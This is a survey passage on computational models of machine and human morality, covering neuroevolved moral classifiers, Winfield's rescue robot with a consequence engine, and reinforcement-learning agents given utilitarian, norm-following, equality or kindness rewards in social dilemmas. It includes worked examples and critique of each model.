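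Muntean and Howard argue that neuroevolution is a promising way to produce the network. In neuroevolution, a program generates many networks with random weights and scores each one, here on how well it classifies the training cases. It keeps the best networks, copies them with small random changes and repeats the process. In NEAT, a method Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, the changes can also add units and connections, so the networks can grow more complicated. The score depends on labelled examples, whereas agents that learn from moral rewards improve through the results of their own actions.

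A very small network, with numbers made up for illustration, shows how this works and where it can fail. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: whether Jack kills Jill, whether innocent lives are saved, and whether Jack makes money. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means right, a negative total means wrong, and zero means neutral. Network 1 has weights of −2, 3 and 0, in that order, and Network 2 has weights of −2, 3 and −1.5.

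| Case | Label | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives | Right | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| Jack kills Jill and makes money | Wrong | −2 (wrong) | −3.5 (wrong) |
| Jack kills Jill, saves innocent lives and makes money | None, new case | 1 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |

Both networks get a perfect score on the two training cases but classify the paid rescuer differently, and selection favors neither. Adding a training case in which Jack makes money without hurting anyone, labelled neutral, eliminates network 2, which would classify that case as wrong. But a network with one more unit, which subtracts 3 only when killing and money occur together, would classify all three training cases correctly and still classify the paid rescuer's action as wrong. NEAT can add such a unit. Networks that fit the training set can therefore classify a new case differently,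 and which answer the agent gives may depend on chance events during evolution.

### Which ethical assumptions remain

Muntean and Howard describe the model as minimal in its ethical assumptions. It does leave out a good deal: nobody has to write down a principle such as "maximise welfare" or "never lie" for the agent to apply. But several ethical choices have only moved from the rules to the data:

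- Someone decides which facts to record. In the example above, the network cannot take Jill's consent into account, because there is no input for it.
- Someone supplies the labels, or treats common behaviour as acceptable behaviour. An agent trained on the typical conduct of a slave-owning society would learn to classify slavery as neutral or right.
- The three classes leave no room for an act that is good but beyond the call of duty, or for a dilemma in which every option is wrong.
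- The scoring rule has to say how bad each mistake is. Counting every mistake equally means that calling a murder neutral costs no more than calling a haircut wrong.

The example in the 2017 paper also makes assumptions. It is derived from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat ethics", which compares rich countries to lifeboats with limited room and poor people to swimmers who want to get in. A lifeboat has a fixed number of seats, so the question of who should have built more boats doesn't arise.

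Howard and Muntean wrote code for the model in MATLAB and offer it on request, along with the data. But they assess the lifeboat example and the extension to NEAT only briefly, and the 2016 paper describes the agent as "supposedly able" to deal with new situations. The model is therefore better evidence that one can specify such an agent without moral rules than that the agent would judge well.

Later researchers took up parts of the idea. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, develops a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics. Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, use NEAT to optimise one of three agents that choose actions in a text adventure game written by a language model. They give the agents a drive for self-preservation and study its ethical implications, rather than using evolution to fit an agent to people's moral judgements,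 as the earlier work did.

### Deciding who counts

A classifier starts from a description in which someone has already marked Jill as a person who can be wronged. Beal and Gogia (2021), in *Cognition in moral space*, focus on this earlier step of marking who can be wronged. They also aim to explain how people make moral judgements, rather than to build a machine that makes them. Their model consists of formal hypotheses and needs no training data.

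The input is an object as a particular person perceives it. The person places it along a few morally relevant dimensions, which together form a "moral space". A subjective "morality threshold" then determines which things count as moral subjects and objects. The output is a moral judgement. In Beal and Gogia's account, this judgement arises directly from perceiving the object, without appeal to moral rules or abstract values. They regard such values as side-effects of the process.

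The idea builds on Beal's earlier *A Critique of the Debate Over Monism and Pluralism in Moral Psychology*, which rejects the question of whether all moral values reduce to one. Beal argues there that "ontological frames" are more basic than values, and that values are the wrong unit of analysis. A frame defines who the subjects and objects are and what relation between them is proper.

An invented example with a single dimension shows how this could explain a disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben rate how much various animals can feel, on a scale from 0 to 10. Both put a dog at 7 and a lobster at 4, but Anna's threshold is 3 and Ben's is 5. Anna thinks it is wrong to boil a lobster alive and Ben doesn't, although both would say that cruelty is wrong. If Ben read about lobster nervous systems and raised his rating of the lobster to 6, his judgement would change but his stated values would not.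 The same would happen if he lowered his threshold to 3.

The psychologists Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) also derive moral judgement from perception. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, they propose that people judge moral cases by a template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. They link perceived agency to the moral agent and perceived experience, the capacity to feel, to the patient. On their account, a business executive who harms a child fits the template better than a child who harms an executive. Ramezani and Xu, in *Moral Association Graph*, also use a small model, but theirs infers moral relevance from a network of word associations and draws on psychological data.

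A threshold explains most when people disagree about who or what matters, and much less when they agree. If a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, both patients are far above anyone's threshold, but the doctor still has to choose. Beal and Gogia can appeal to the part of the frame that specifies the proper relation between subject and object. But "a doctor should treat the sicker patient first" is a proper relation that looks very much like a moral rule. The more their account relies on this part of the frame, the weaker the claim that judgement needs no rules.

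The claim that values are side-effects is also hard to test by prediction alone. In a rival model, Ben holds the value "do not harm creatures that can feel" and applies it to whatever he thinks can feel. This model would predict the same verdicts on lobsters. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter would have to change people's values while keeping their perception of the object fixed, or the reverse, and see which change affects their judgements.

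### A robot that simulates consequences

The models so far only output a verdict. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that acts on a prediction of harm. Its "consequence engine", an internal model of the robot and its surroundings, simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the danger of the predicted result for everyone present, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Their introductory example has a robot and a human near a hole in the ground.

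| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

A separate layer then applies a short rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that leaves the human in the least danger. Here it chooses "ahead right", because a slow collision is less dangerous for the human than a fall.

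Winfield and colleagues note that the rule resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The robot may break the first half of the law by bumping into someone in order to obey the second half. As written, the rule also gives the human absolute priority. If one action had a danger score of 0 for the robot and 2 for the human, and another had 10 for the robot and 1 for the human, the robot would choose the second and destroy itself to spare the human one point of danger.

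The experiment used small wheeled robots called e-pucks and a virtual hole. Robot A had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 cm to reach a goal. The hole, which was 60 cm square and which only A could detect, lay in its path. A second e-puck, H, stood in for the human and drove straight towards the hole. H could sense obstacles and steer around them, so A could save H by getting in its way.

Every half second, the consequence engine started afresh from the robots' current positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement before the next update. This was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 possible actions, which were moves to different points on a grid. Each point's score depended on how far it would bring A towards its goal. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a stronger term favoured points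 that brought A closer to that robot.

A relied on a motion-tracking system for the positions and on a laptop, connected by WiFi, to run the simulation. The researchers had programmed the arena's layout into the simulation in advance, so A could not have handled a hole that moved.

| Trial | Robots heading for the hole besides A | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not stated | A avoided the hole every time |
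| 2 | One | Not stated | A rescued H every time |
| 3 | Two | 33 | A rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9% |

### Why the robot dithered

The percentages in the third trial correspond to 19 runs in which A rescued at least one robot, including 3 in which it rescued both. It rescued exactly one in 16 runs and neither in 14. Across all 33 runs, it saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger, or a third, whereas it saved every robot when only one was in danger. With so few runs, the true rate of rescuing at least one could reasonably lie anywhere between about 40% and 75%.

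In the runs that failed completely, both robots were equally far from the hole and heading towards it, and the engine did not favour either. A moved as if to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. Winfield's blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014) describes one of these runs as having "really great dithering". Because the engine keeps no memory from one update to the next, A can abandon a robot it has begun to approach. However, starting afresh at each update helps in the second trial, where it corrects A's mistaken assumption that H will travel in a perfectly straight line.

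The successes came from noise. The robots' starting positions and times varied slightly between runs, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. A then went to that robot and, if there was still time, to the other.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two robots, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and that engineers should not settle it on their own. This is reasonable if the robots stand for, say, a child and an adult, but less convincing for their actual experiment, where the two are identical. Hardly any ethicists would prefer saving nobody to saving one at random. Much of the failure was an engineering problem, because A did not stick to a choice. If it had tossed a coin and kept to the result, it would probably have rescued at least one robot far more often.

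The short rule about the hole has a related gap. It requires the robot to minimise danger to "the human", but doesn't specify how to choose when there are two humans and one action gives them scores of 4 and 10 while another gives them 10 and 4. Someone has to decide whether to add the scores, use only the worse one or do something else, and each option applies a different ethical principle.

### What changed in later work

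Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two real robots with even limited moral principles, this one and one by Anderson and Anderson from 2010. Most other work was theoretical or ran only in simulation, and existing designs relied on formal logic.

Later experiments kept the idea of predicting the results of actions but changed the task. In one, the robot watches another player move towards one of several response buttons and predicts whether each of its own five possible actions will lead to a reward for the player or for itself. If the player is heading for the wrong button, the robot waves its arms and points to the right one. Otherwise, it leaves the player alone. Changing a single line of code made the robot competitive, and changing that line again made it aggressive. The moral content of this design therefore lies almost entirely in that line, because foreseeing what will happen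 to someone is equally useful for helping and for harming them.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, make the more radical proposal that a robot's morality should grow out of its own internal values, its interactions with others and simple versions of social emotions. They object to rules like Asimov's because a robot would need to understand the rules fully, foresee their consequences and perceive every situation correctly. In their basic scenario, a robot sees one agent hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot should recognise who caused the harm, enter a state such as anger or compassion, and reproach or stop the attacker.

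One paper represents an emotional state by four numbers, for hope, fear, relief and frustration. The state's overall value is hope plus relief, minus fear and frustration. A state with 0.1 for hope, 0.6 for fear and nothing else has a value of −0.5. Shame works like fear, except that the expected bad event is a social punishment such as scorn. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no test of a complete moral robot. Many philosophers would also dispute that such numbers amount to emotions, since a robot could store 0.6 under "fear" without being afraid of anything.

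### Do these agents respond to reasons?

A common objection to all such machines is that they produce or avoid certain outcomes without grasping why those outcomes matter. In a recent version, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems, however sophisticated, lack genuine agency because they work within pre-programmed objectives, and lack full autonomy because they cannot reflect critically on themselves. They leave open whether future systems could overcome these limits.

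Robot A fits this description closely, but the experiments show a little more than matching outcomes. The first two trials test part of what Semler means by responding to moral reasons, because the morally relevant facts differ between them. In both trials, A starts from the same place with the same goal. It leaves its usual path only when H is in danger, and returns to the path afterwards. Its behaviour therefore depends on a fact that is a moral reason for people in similar situations.

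However, A does not understand that it is a reason. In the simulation, the hole is a rectangle with a high number attached. If the experimenters had called the rectangle a shelter and left the number unchanged, A would have kept H out of it just as reliably. A also fails the test of moral understanding that Semler adopts, because it cannot explain why anything is wrong. Language models can produce such explanations, which raises the separate problem of distinguishing understanding from imitation.

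Winfield's own claims are modest enough that the objection does not refute them. He and his colleagues call the robot "minimally ethical" and say that it is not ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. Elsewhere, Winfield quotes a defence that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but may not be able to choose the right action all things considered. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper whose contributors answer separately, he calls his research a scientific attempt to find out whether moral behaviour can be modelled computationally. He remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

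Two other contributors, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, go further and welcome the fact that their machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, because they think the blame for unethical behaviour should fall on the designers and builders. Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, warns that researchers can distort the whole debate when they describe machines with words that normally apply to people. For example, readers who see the term "ethical robot" are likely to remember the adjective and forget the disclaimer.

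The objection is more damaging to Howard and Muntean because they make a stronger claim, that artificial morality is possible within "moral dispositional functionalism". Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects, so anything that plays the role of moral competence would be moral competence. But besides sorting actions correctly, morally competent people can usually say what made an action wrong, and they can change their minds when someone shows them a relevant difference. A network that outputs only a verdict such as "wrong" does not fill that role, even by a functionalist's standard. The two networks that agreed about Jack and Jill also show that correct answers alone don't reveal what an agent is responding to.

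Beal and Gogia's model also bears on the objection. If people judge others directly from how they perceive them and add principles afterwards, then a machine that judges without principles is more like us than the critics suppose. This would still only describe how people judge, not how they should. Many of those judgements are bad, and people often correct them by asking for reasons.

In the joint paper, Winfield says he is convinced that ethical behaviour requires, among other things, an agent that can model itself and others and predict the consequences of their actions. His experiments show that an internal model can be enough for a simple rescue, but not that it is necessary. A robot with no simulation, programmed to drive towards any robot that came near the hole, might also have passed the second trial. Testing whether a model is necessary would require running both robots on the same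 tasks, including some where the nearest robot is not the one in danger.

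## Agents that learn from moral rewards

The rescue robot followed a rule that its designers wrote, and the moral classifier learned from labelled cases. A reinforcement learner is guided only by a numerical reward, so a designer who wants it to act on a moral theory has to turn the theory into a reward function, a formula for calculating that reward. The agent uses its rewards to learn a policy, which specifies a move for every situation it can be in. It learns the same way whether the reward represents kindness or money. A reward that the designer adds to the environment's own reward, or substitutes for it, is called an intrinsic reward.

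### A gridworld for fair dealing

In 2020, the philosopher Julia Haas proposed studying moral cognition with "moral gridworlds". A gridworld is a simple simulated environment, usually a board of squares, in which a program learns from reward. Haas's main example, about fairness, uses the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low offers. Haas's agent would have to learn a trade-off between profit and fair dealing. Her paper does not report a trained agent.

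To illustrate such a trade-off with an invented example, suppose an agent divides ten coins with a responder who refuses any offer below three. If the agent's reward is the coins it keeps, it will learn to offer three and keep seven. Suppose the designer then subtracts *w* times the difference between the two shares from the agent's reward. Offering three now brings 7 − 4*w* and offering five brings 5, so the agent learns to split the coins equally if *w* is above 1/2. However, if the responder refuses anything below five, an agent with no reward for fairness will also learn to offer five.

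So the same fair offers can come from quite different rewards. Similarly, Haas points out that although the game appears to track fairness, it doesn't necessarily explain how fairness works. She needs the game only as a benchmark of human behaviour, and thinks that building a learner to match it may be one way to start finding the explanation. She also suggests that multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each value, may be the better choice if honesty is added to money and fairness.

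Haas argues more broadly, including in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, that reinforcement learning principles can help researchers study human moral cognition and design moral machines.

### Four moral theories as formulas

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained agents whose rewards come from moral theories. One of their games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. A selfish agent's reward is its own points. A moral agent instead receives an intrinsic reward, calculated from a formula that may or may not include its own points. In the formulas, *r* is the agent's points in the round, *r*′ is its partner's points, and ξ is a constant that the researchers set to 5.

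- The utilitarian agent's reward is *r* + *r*′.
- The norm-following agent, which the paper calls "Deontological", gets −ξ if it defects on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The equality-seeking agent's reward is 1 − |*r* − *r*′| / (*r* + *r*′).
- The kind agent gets ξ if it cooperates and 0 if it defects.

The table applies these formulas to the four possible outcomes of a round.

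| Agent's move, partner's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Norm-following | Equality-seeking | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | −5 or 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | −5 or 0 | 1 | 0 |

The norm-following agent has two possible rewards for defecting, depending on what its partner did in the previous round. It loses 5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in that round, even if the partner defects now.

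A utilitarian agent gains 1 by cooperating, whatever its partner does, and a kind agent gains 5. An equality-seeking agent's reward depends instead on how evenly the points are split. When one player exploits the other, the points are 4 and 1, so the reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. When both defect, they get 2 each, and the reward is 1 − 0/4 = 1, the same as for mutual cooperation. The agent therefore does best by making the same move as its partner, and it gets the same reward whether both do well or both do badly. Philosophers raise a similar complaint, known as the levelling-down objection, against theories that value equality for its own sake. They object that such theories imply there is something good about making the better-off worse off, even when nobody benefits.

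A kind agent also gets the same reward whether its partner cooperates or exploits it. It never gives up any reward, so it doesn't face the kind of trade-off Haas had in mind. The size of the kindness reward doesn't affect the best policy, since there is no other reward to weigh it against. If the agent also received its game points, any kindness reward above 1 would make cooperation the better move in a round, because defecting never gains more than one point.

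Tennant and colleagues also built an agent that mixes two virtues. Its reward is β times the equality reward plus (1 − β) times a kindness reward scaled down to 1. With β at 0.5, cooperating gives a reward of 1, compared with 0.2 for defecting, if the partner cooperates, and 0.7, compared with 0.5, if the partner defects.

### From rewards to a policy

The agents in this study use the Q-learning rule described earlier. Each agent observes the two moves from the previous round, so there are four possible situations. With two moves available in each, the agent learns eight value estimates, which all start at zero. At first the agent moves at random, and over the 10,000 rounds of a run it relies more and more on its estimates. The step size α is 0.01 and the weight on future reward, γ, is 0.9. Both players learn at once, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times.

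The kind agent's estimates move towards 50 for cooperating and 45 for defecting. Cooperating forever gives a reward of 5 in every round, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 in total when each round's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. Defecting once and then cooperating forever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45. These values are the same in all four situations, so the agent learns to cooperate in all of them.

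### What pairs of agents learned

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. At the end of training, the utilitarian, norm-following, kind and mixed agents always cooperated, even with the selfish agent, which exploited them in every run.

The equality-seeking agent always ended in mutual defection with a selfish partner, and in half of the runs with another equality-seeker. Both results fit an agent that does best by matching its partner. The equality-seeker also exploited cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, which cannot be its best policy, since exploiting them gives it a reward of 0.4 and cooperating gives it 1. Tennant and colleagues found that it had not finished learning, and that in longer runs it slowly came to cooperate fully. The formula explains this change when the partner cooperates steadily, but not why two equality-seekers would prefer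 mutual cooperation, since they get 1 for either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

The norm-following agent's cooperation with selfish partners is also puzzling. Conditional cooperation, the norm it is meant to follow, normally includes withholding cooperation from people who don't cooperate. But the reward only penalizes defecting against a cooperator. After a partner defects, cooperating and defecting both give a reward of 0, and the agent can avoid all later penalties either way. Starting from the published initial values, the update rule keeps the agent's estimates for both moves in this situation at exactly zero. The agent's move then depends on how the program breaks ties, so neither the moral theory nor the reward explains why selfish partners always exploit it.

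The researchers also ran two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 2. Even selfish agents avoided mutual defection in more than three quarters of runs of this game. Two equality-seekers ended in mutual defection in 40% of runs, although it gives both their lowest payoff. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, the highest payoff, but cooperating alone gives only 1. Two equality-seekers still ended in mutual defection in 48% of runs.

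Tennant and colleagues measured how equal the players' points were over a whole run. The equality-seeking agent did worse on this measure than the other moral agents in all three games. Agents rewarded for kindness or for the total number of points did better because they reliably settled into cooperation with each other. Combining the rewards for equality and kindness improved equality but did not protect the agent from exploitation, because the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kind one. It became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

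### Mixed populations that choose their partners

People usually have some choice about whom they deal with. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave agents this choice in mixed populations of 16. Besides the selfish type and the four moral types, there were four antisocial types with the moral rewards reversed: one is rewarded for a low total payoff, one for defecting on cooperators, one for inequality and one for any defection. They compared nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type.

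In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent sees everyone's last move, picks a partner and plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with that partner. An agent uses one small neural network to choose partners and another to choose moves, and both networks learn from the same reward. The study differs from the earlier one in its payoffs as well as in partner choice. An exploited player gets 0 instead of 1, and mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of 2.

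By the end, about 70% of moves were cooperative in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. Where most agents were norm-followers, about 60% of moves were cooperative, although the norm-followers themselves cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to pick antisocial partners, who then exploited them.

Norm-followers choose defectors because they can only lose reward by defecting on a partner whose last move was cooperative. All agents in the study make a random move 5% of the time, so even a perfect norm-follower defects by accident in 2.5% of games. With a cooperative partner, it loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 reward per game. With a partner who has just defected, it loses nothing. No other part of the reward differs between partners, so this small penalty makes defectors the better choice. The norm-followers kept to their norm and earned the fewest game points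 of all nine types, while some of the antisocial agents did especially well among them. Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour "self-sabotaging" and warn that narrowly defined norms can harm a whole population.

More encouragingly, the study found that the selfish agent cooperated in almost 40% of its moves among equality-seekers, about as often as they did. In most populations it learned to defect nearly all the time. Among utilitarians it cooperated more than usual at first, but this fell to about 10% in the second half of training. The utilitarians therefore had less influence on the selfish agent than the equality-seekers did, even though utilitarians cooperated most reliably and equality-seekers cooperated less than half the time.

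A likely explanation is that equality-seekers do best by matching their partners. If an agent can see only its partner's last move, copying that move is a good way to match the next one, and this is what tit-for-tat does. A selfish agent that meets many such partners can gain from cooperating, whereas it can exploit a utilitarian without consequences. But the population of equality-seekers reached its relatively high level of equality about as much through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation, and it cooperated less overall than the populations dominated by utilitarian, kind or norm-following agents.

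### Virtues as adjustable dispositions

These studies reward single acts of kindness, but virtue ethics is concerned with character. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built agents with something closer to a character. He found Howard and Muntean's plan to evolve virtuous networks promising in theory but infeasible in practice, partly because they did not say clearly how to measure a network's fitness. His own agents are much simpler, with three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), each represented by a number between −1 and +1. For courage, −1 is cowardice and +1 is recklessness, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes.

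The agents live in BridgeWorld, a simulation with a central island and four surrounding ones. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time and moves every four days. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. It gains 1.25 units of food if it chose the right island and then eats 1 unit, so in the long run it needs to find food on four days out of five. Agents starve when they run out. Three situations call for a virtue:

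- Another agent asks where the food is. An agent with honesty above 0 tells the truth if it knows the answer, and one with honesty below 0 names the wrong island.
- Another agent has fallen in and calls for help. The strength of the stream is a random number between −1 and +1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than this number. If the attempt fails, both drown.
- Another agent begs for food. An agent with generosity above 0 gives some away.

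Stenseke uses reward to represent flourishing, which Aristotle called *eudaimonia*. The type of reward determines what counts as flourishing for an agent, and its value measures how much of it the agent has obtained. After each response, the agent changes the relevant virtue by 0.1. If an agent with a generosity of 0.3 gives food away and its reward goes up, its generosity rises to 0.4. If its reward goes down, its generosity falls to 0.2, and after a few more such experiences the agent stops giving.

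Stenseke compared three types of reward. Selfish agents gain reward by ignoring others' calls for help and lose it by helping. Agents of the second type gain reward when praised and lose it when blamed, and other agents praise honesty, rescues and gifts. The third type combines selfish and selfless goals. In some experiments, agents could also learn from moral exemplars. An agent meets another at random and copies all its virtues if the other has the same type of reward and has obtained more of it. Dead agents are replaced by new ones, which usually have the average virtues of two randomly chosen agents, so some evolution occurs even without learning.

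The table gives the mean death rates after 1,000 days in ten runs with 100 agents, all with the same type of reward.

| Reward | Learning from outcomes | Also copying exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless hybrid | 1.84 | 1.80 |

These figures appear to be daily deaths divided by five, the scale Stenseke uses in his graphs. About ten agents fall in each day, and all of them drown if nobody helps, so a selfish population could hardly lose only three. If so, the selfish agents lost about 15 a day and the best hybrid population lost 9.

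The hybrid clearly did best. Praise and blame had surprisingly little effect, since the difference from agents that learned nothing was small compared with how much those agents' results varied between runs. Stenseke attributes this to praise encouraging recklessness and self-sacrifice in a harsh environment.

A calculation made for this report, using his rescue rule, supports this. If the stream has strength *s*, a rescue attempt fails with probability (1 + *s*)/2. Both agents die when it fails, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + *s*. Without an attempt, one agent dies. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only if *s* is below zero, and the best value for courage is 0, halfway between the extremes. If every agent has this value, an average of 0.75 agents die per fall. The average rises to one if all agents are complete cowards, and also if all are completely reckless, because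 failed rescues cancel out the successful ones. A population that praises every rescue pushes courage towards +1 and so loses nearly as many agents as one that never attempts a rescue.

So in BridgeWorld the golden mean of courage, meaning its best value, depends on the formula that the designer chose for the odds in rescues. The agents do not start with this value, and the experiment tests which rewards bring them closer to behaviour that keeps the population alive.

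Exemplars made outcomes much worse for selfish agents, possibly because honesty doesn't affect a selfish agent's reward. Agents that copy a successful liar can then become dishonest too, and more agents go hungry. The published description is also inconsistent about begging, which is a problem for anyone rebuilding the model. According to the text, more selfish agents are more likely to beg, but in the formula the tendency to beg rises with generosity.

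Stenseke considers the objection that his model is really a form of consequentialism, since outcomes drive the learning. He replies that the agent's character produces its actions, and outcomes only shape that character over time. This fairly describes the program, in which a single number for generosity governs every request for food. But he judges the populations by their death rates, and he acknowledges that such a measure can miss values such as justice and freedom. Virtues also never conflict in the model, because each situation involves only one. And since all agents in a run have the same type of reward, the model doesn't show whether the hybrid agents could hold out against selfish ones, which the cooperative agents of Tennant and colleagues had trouble doing.

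### Cooperation without a moral reward

Selfish learners can also come to cooperate, so cooperation among agents with moral rewards does not by itself show that the rewards caused it. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) models agents that choose how likely they are to cooperate in response to a partner's last move. Each agent adjusts these probabilities in small steps, in the direction that would currently raise its own payoff against the whole population. Such learners often end up always defecting. Earlier remedies changed the individual learner, for example by giving weight to the group's payoff, much as a utilitarian reward does. In the new model, the agents remain "purely selfish and myopic", but some learn faster than others, and this variation is enough to move the population away from constant defection. Random errors in learning can have a similar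 effect.

Partner choice can also be enough to produce cooperation without a moral reward. Tennant and colleagues based their selection mechanism on a 2020 study by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, in which purely selfish agents came to cooperate because they preferred cooperative partners. Researchers who attribute cooperation to a moral reward therefore need to compare their agents with selfish ones in the same environment, as Tennant and colleagues do in both of their studies.

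*Fairness over Equality*, a 2026 conference paper by Demir, Aydın and colleagues, aims to correct social incentives in asymmetric dilemmas, where the agents are not alike. An invented example shows why rewarding equality alone can fail in these dilemmas. Suppose one agent can pick 8 apples in an hour and another can pick 4, and each keeps what it picks. The equality formula gives 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. The faster agent can raise this to 1 by picking only 4 apples, which leaves it with less and gives the slower agent nothing. A reward based on what each agent contributed or needed would avoid this, but the designer would have to choose between contribution and need.

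### What if the designer wrote the morality in?

The most obvious objection to all these experiments is that the designer put the morality into the reward, so the moral behaviour that results is unsurprising. This is correct for some of the results. For example, the reward table already shows that a kind agent will cooperate with everyone, so running the program only checks that the learning works.

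Other results were hard to predict, even for the people who wrote the rewards. In their 2023 paper, Tennant and colleagues expected utilitarian agents to produce mostly cooperative outcomes if they could choose their partners, but said that the behaviour of equality-seekers would be harder to predict. The norm-following reward led agents to seek out defectors, although nothing in it concerns the choice of partner. The reward for equality produced less equality than the other moral rewards. Such experiments can show that a reasonable-looking formula for a moral idea has effects its designer did not intend. This is useful to engineers and also to philosophers, since writing a vague principle down exactly can reveal a problem with it.

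The results are less informative about the moral theories themselves. The 2024 study does not show that Kantian ethics is self-defeating, because Kant's ethics is about acting from duty, not avoiding a penalty of 5 for one particular move. Someone who valued fair treatment would not look for cheats to deal with just to avoid the risk of treating an honest person unfairly. The norm-followers do the equivalent because their reward penalizes the prohibited move but doesn't include the reason for the prohibition.

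The moral labels are also open to question. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (2026) observes that modellers can often choose whether to interpret a result from an evolutionary model as being about morality, trust or a social contract. A moral reward leaves somewhat less room for interpretation, because its formula specifies what the agent is pursuing. But the norm-following reward could equally represent fear of a fine. Tennant and colleagues classify this reward as an external norm and the reward for kindness as an internal norm, although the agent receives both from the program as a number.

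Instead of writing the reward by hand, designers could have the agent learn moral preferences from people. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023), by the same three researchers, describes methods that infer these preferences entirely from human behaviour or text, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models. The paper also explains why purely hand-written rules are difficult: designers struggle to define them precisely, and the rules may contradict each other. Hand-written moral rewards fall between fixed rules and learned preferences, since the designer states the principle and the agent works out how to act on it. Researchers have since used such rewards to fine-tune language models as well. Learning preferences from people means that no single designer has to choose them, but someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from, as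 with the labels of the moral classifier.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the model is for. People do not choose their first motives either. Parents reward children for sharing, and we do not usually say that a generous adult's generosity belongs to the parents. A motive can therefore be moral even if it came from someone else. The more important difference is that people can later ask whether what they were taught is right, and sometimes reject it. None of these agents can do that, because the reward is their only standard for learning and nothing in the program can revise it.

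A model with a fixed reward does not explain how people come to have moral concerns. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) addresses that question more directly. It offers a computational framework for how people might learn to trade off the interests of different people, including people they dislike, and how a society's morality might change over time as a result.

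## What idealised models can and cannot explain

Every model described so far contains assumptions that its author knows to be false, such as an infinite population or a bargain with a referee who takes the cake away. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood or omission in a model, as when a physicist ignores friction. Mäki (2020) remarks that science appears to have made much progress thanks to idealisations, or despite them. Philosophers disagree about which is true of models of morality.

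### Three kinds of idealisation

The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), distinguishes idealisations by the modeller's reason for making them:

- Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem so that someone can solve it. The modeller would prefer the realistic version and hopes to restore it when better mathematics or faster computers allow.
- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. The omissions are the point of the model, so a faster computer gives no reason to undo them.
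- Multiple-models idealisation uses several models with incompatible assumptions, because no single model does everything the researcher wants.

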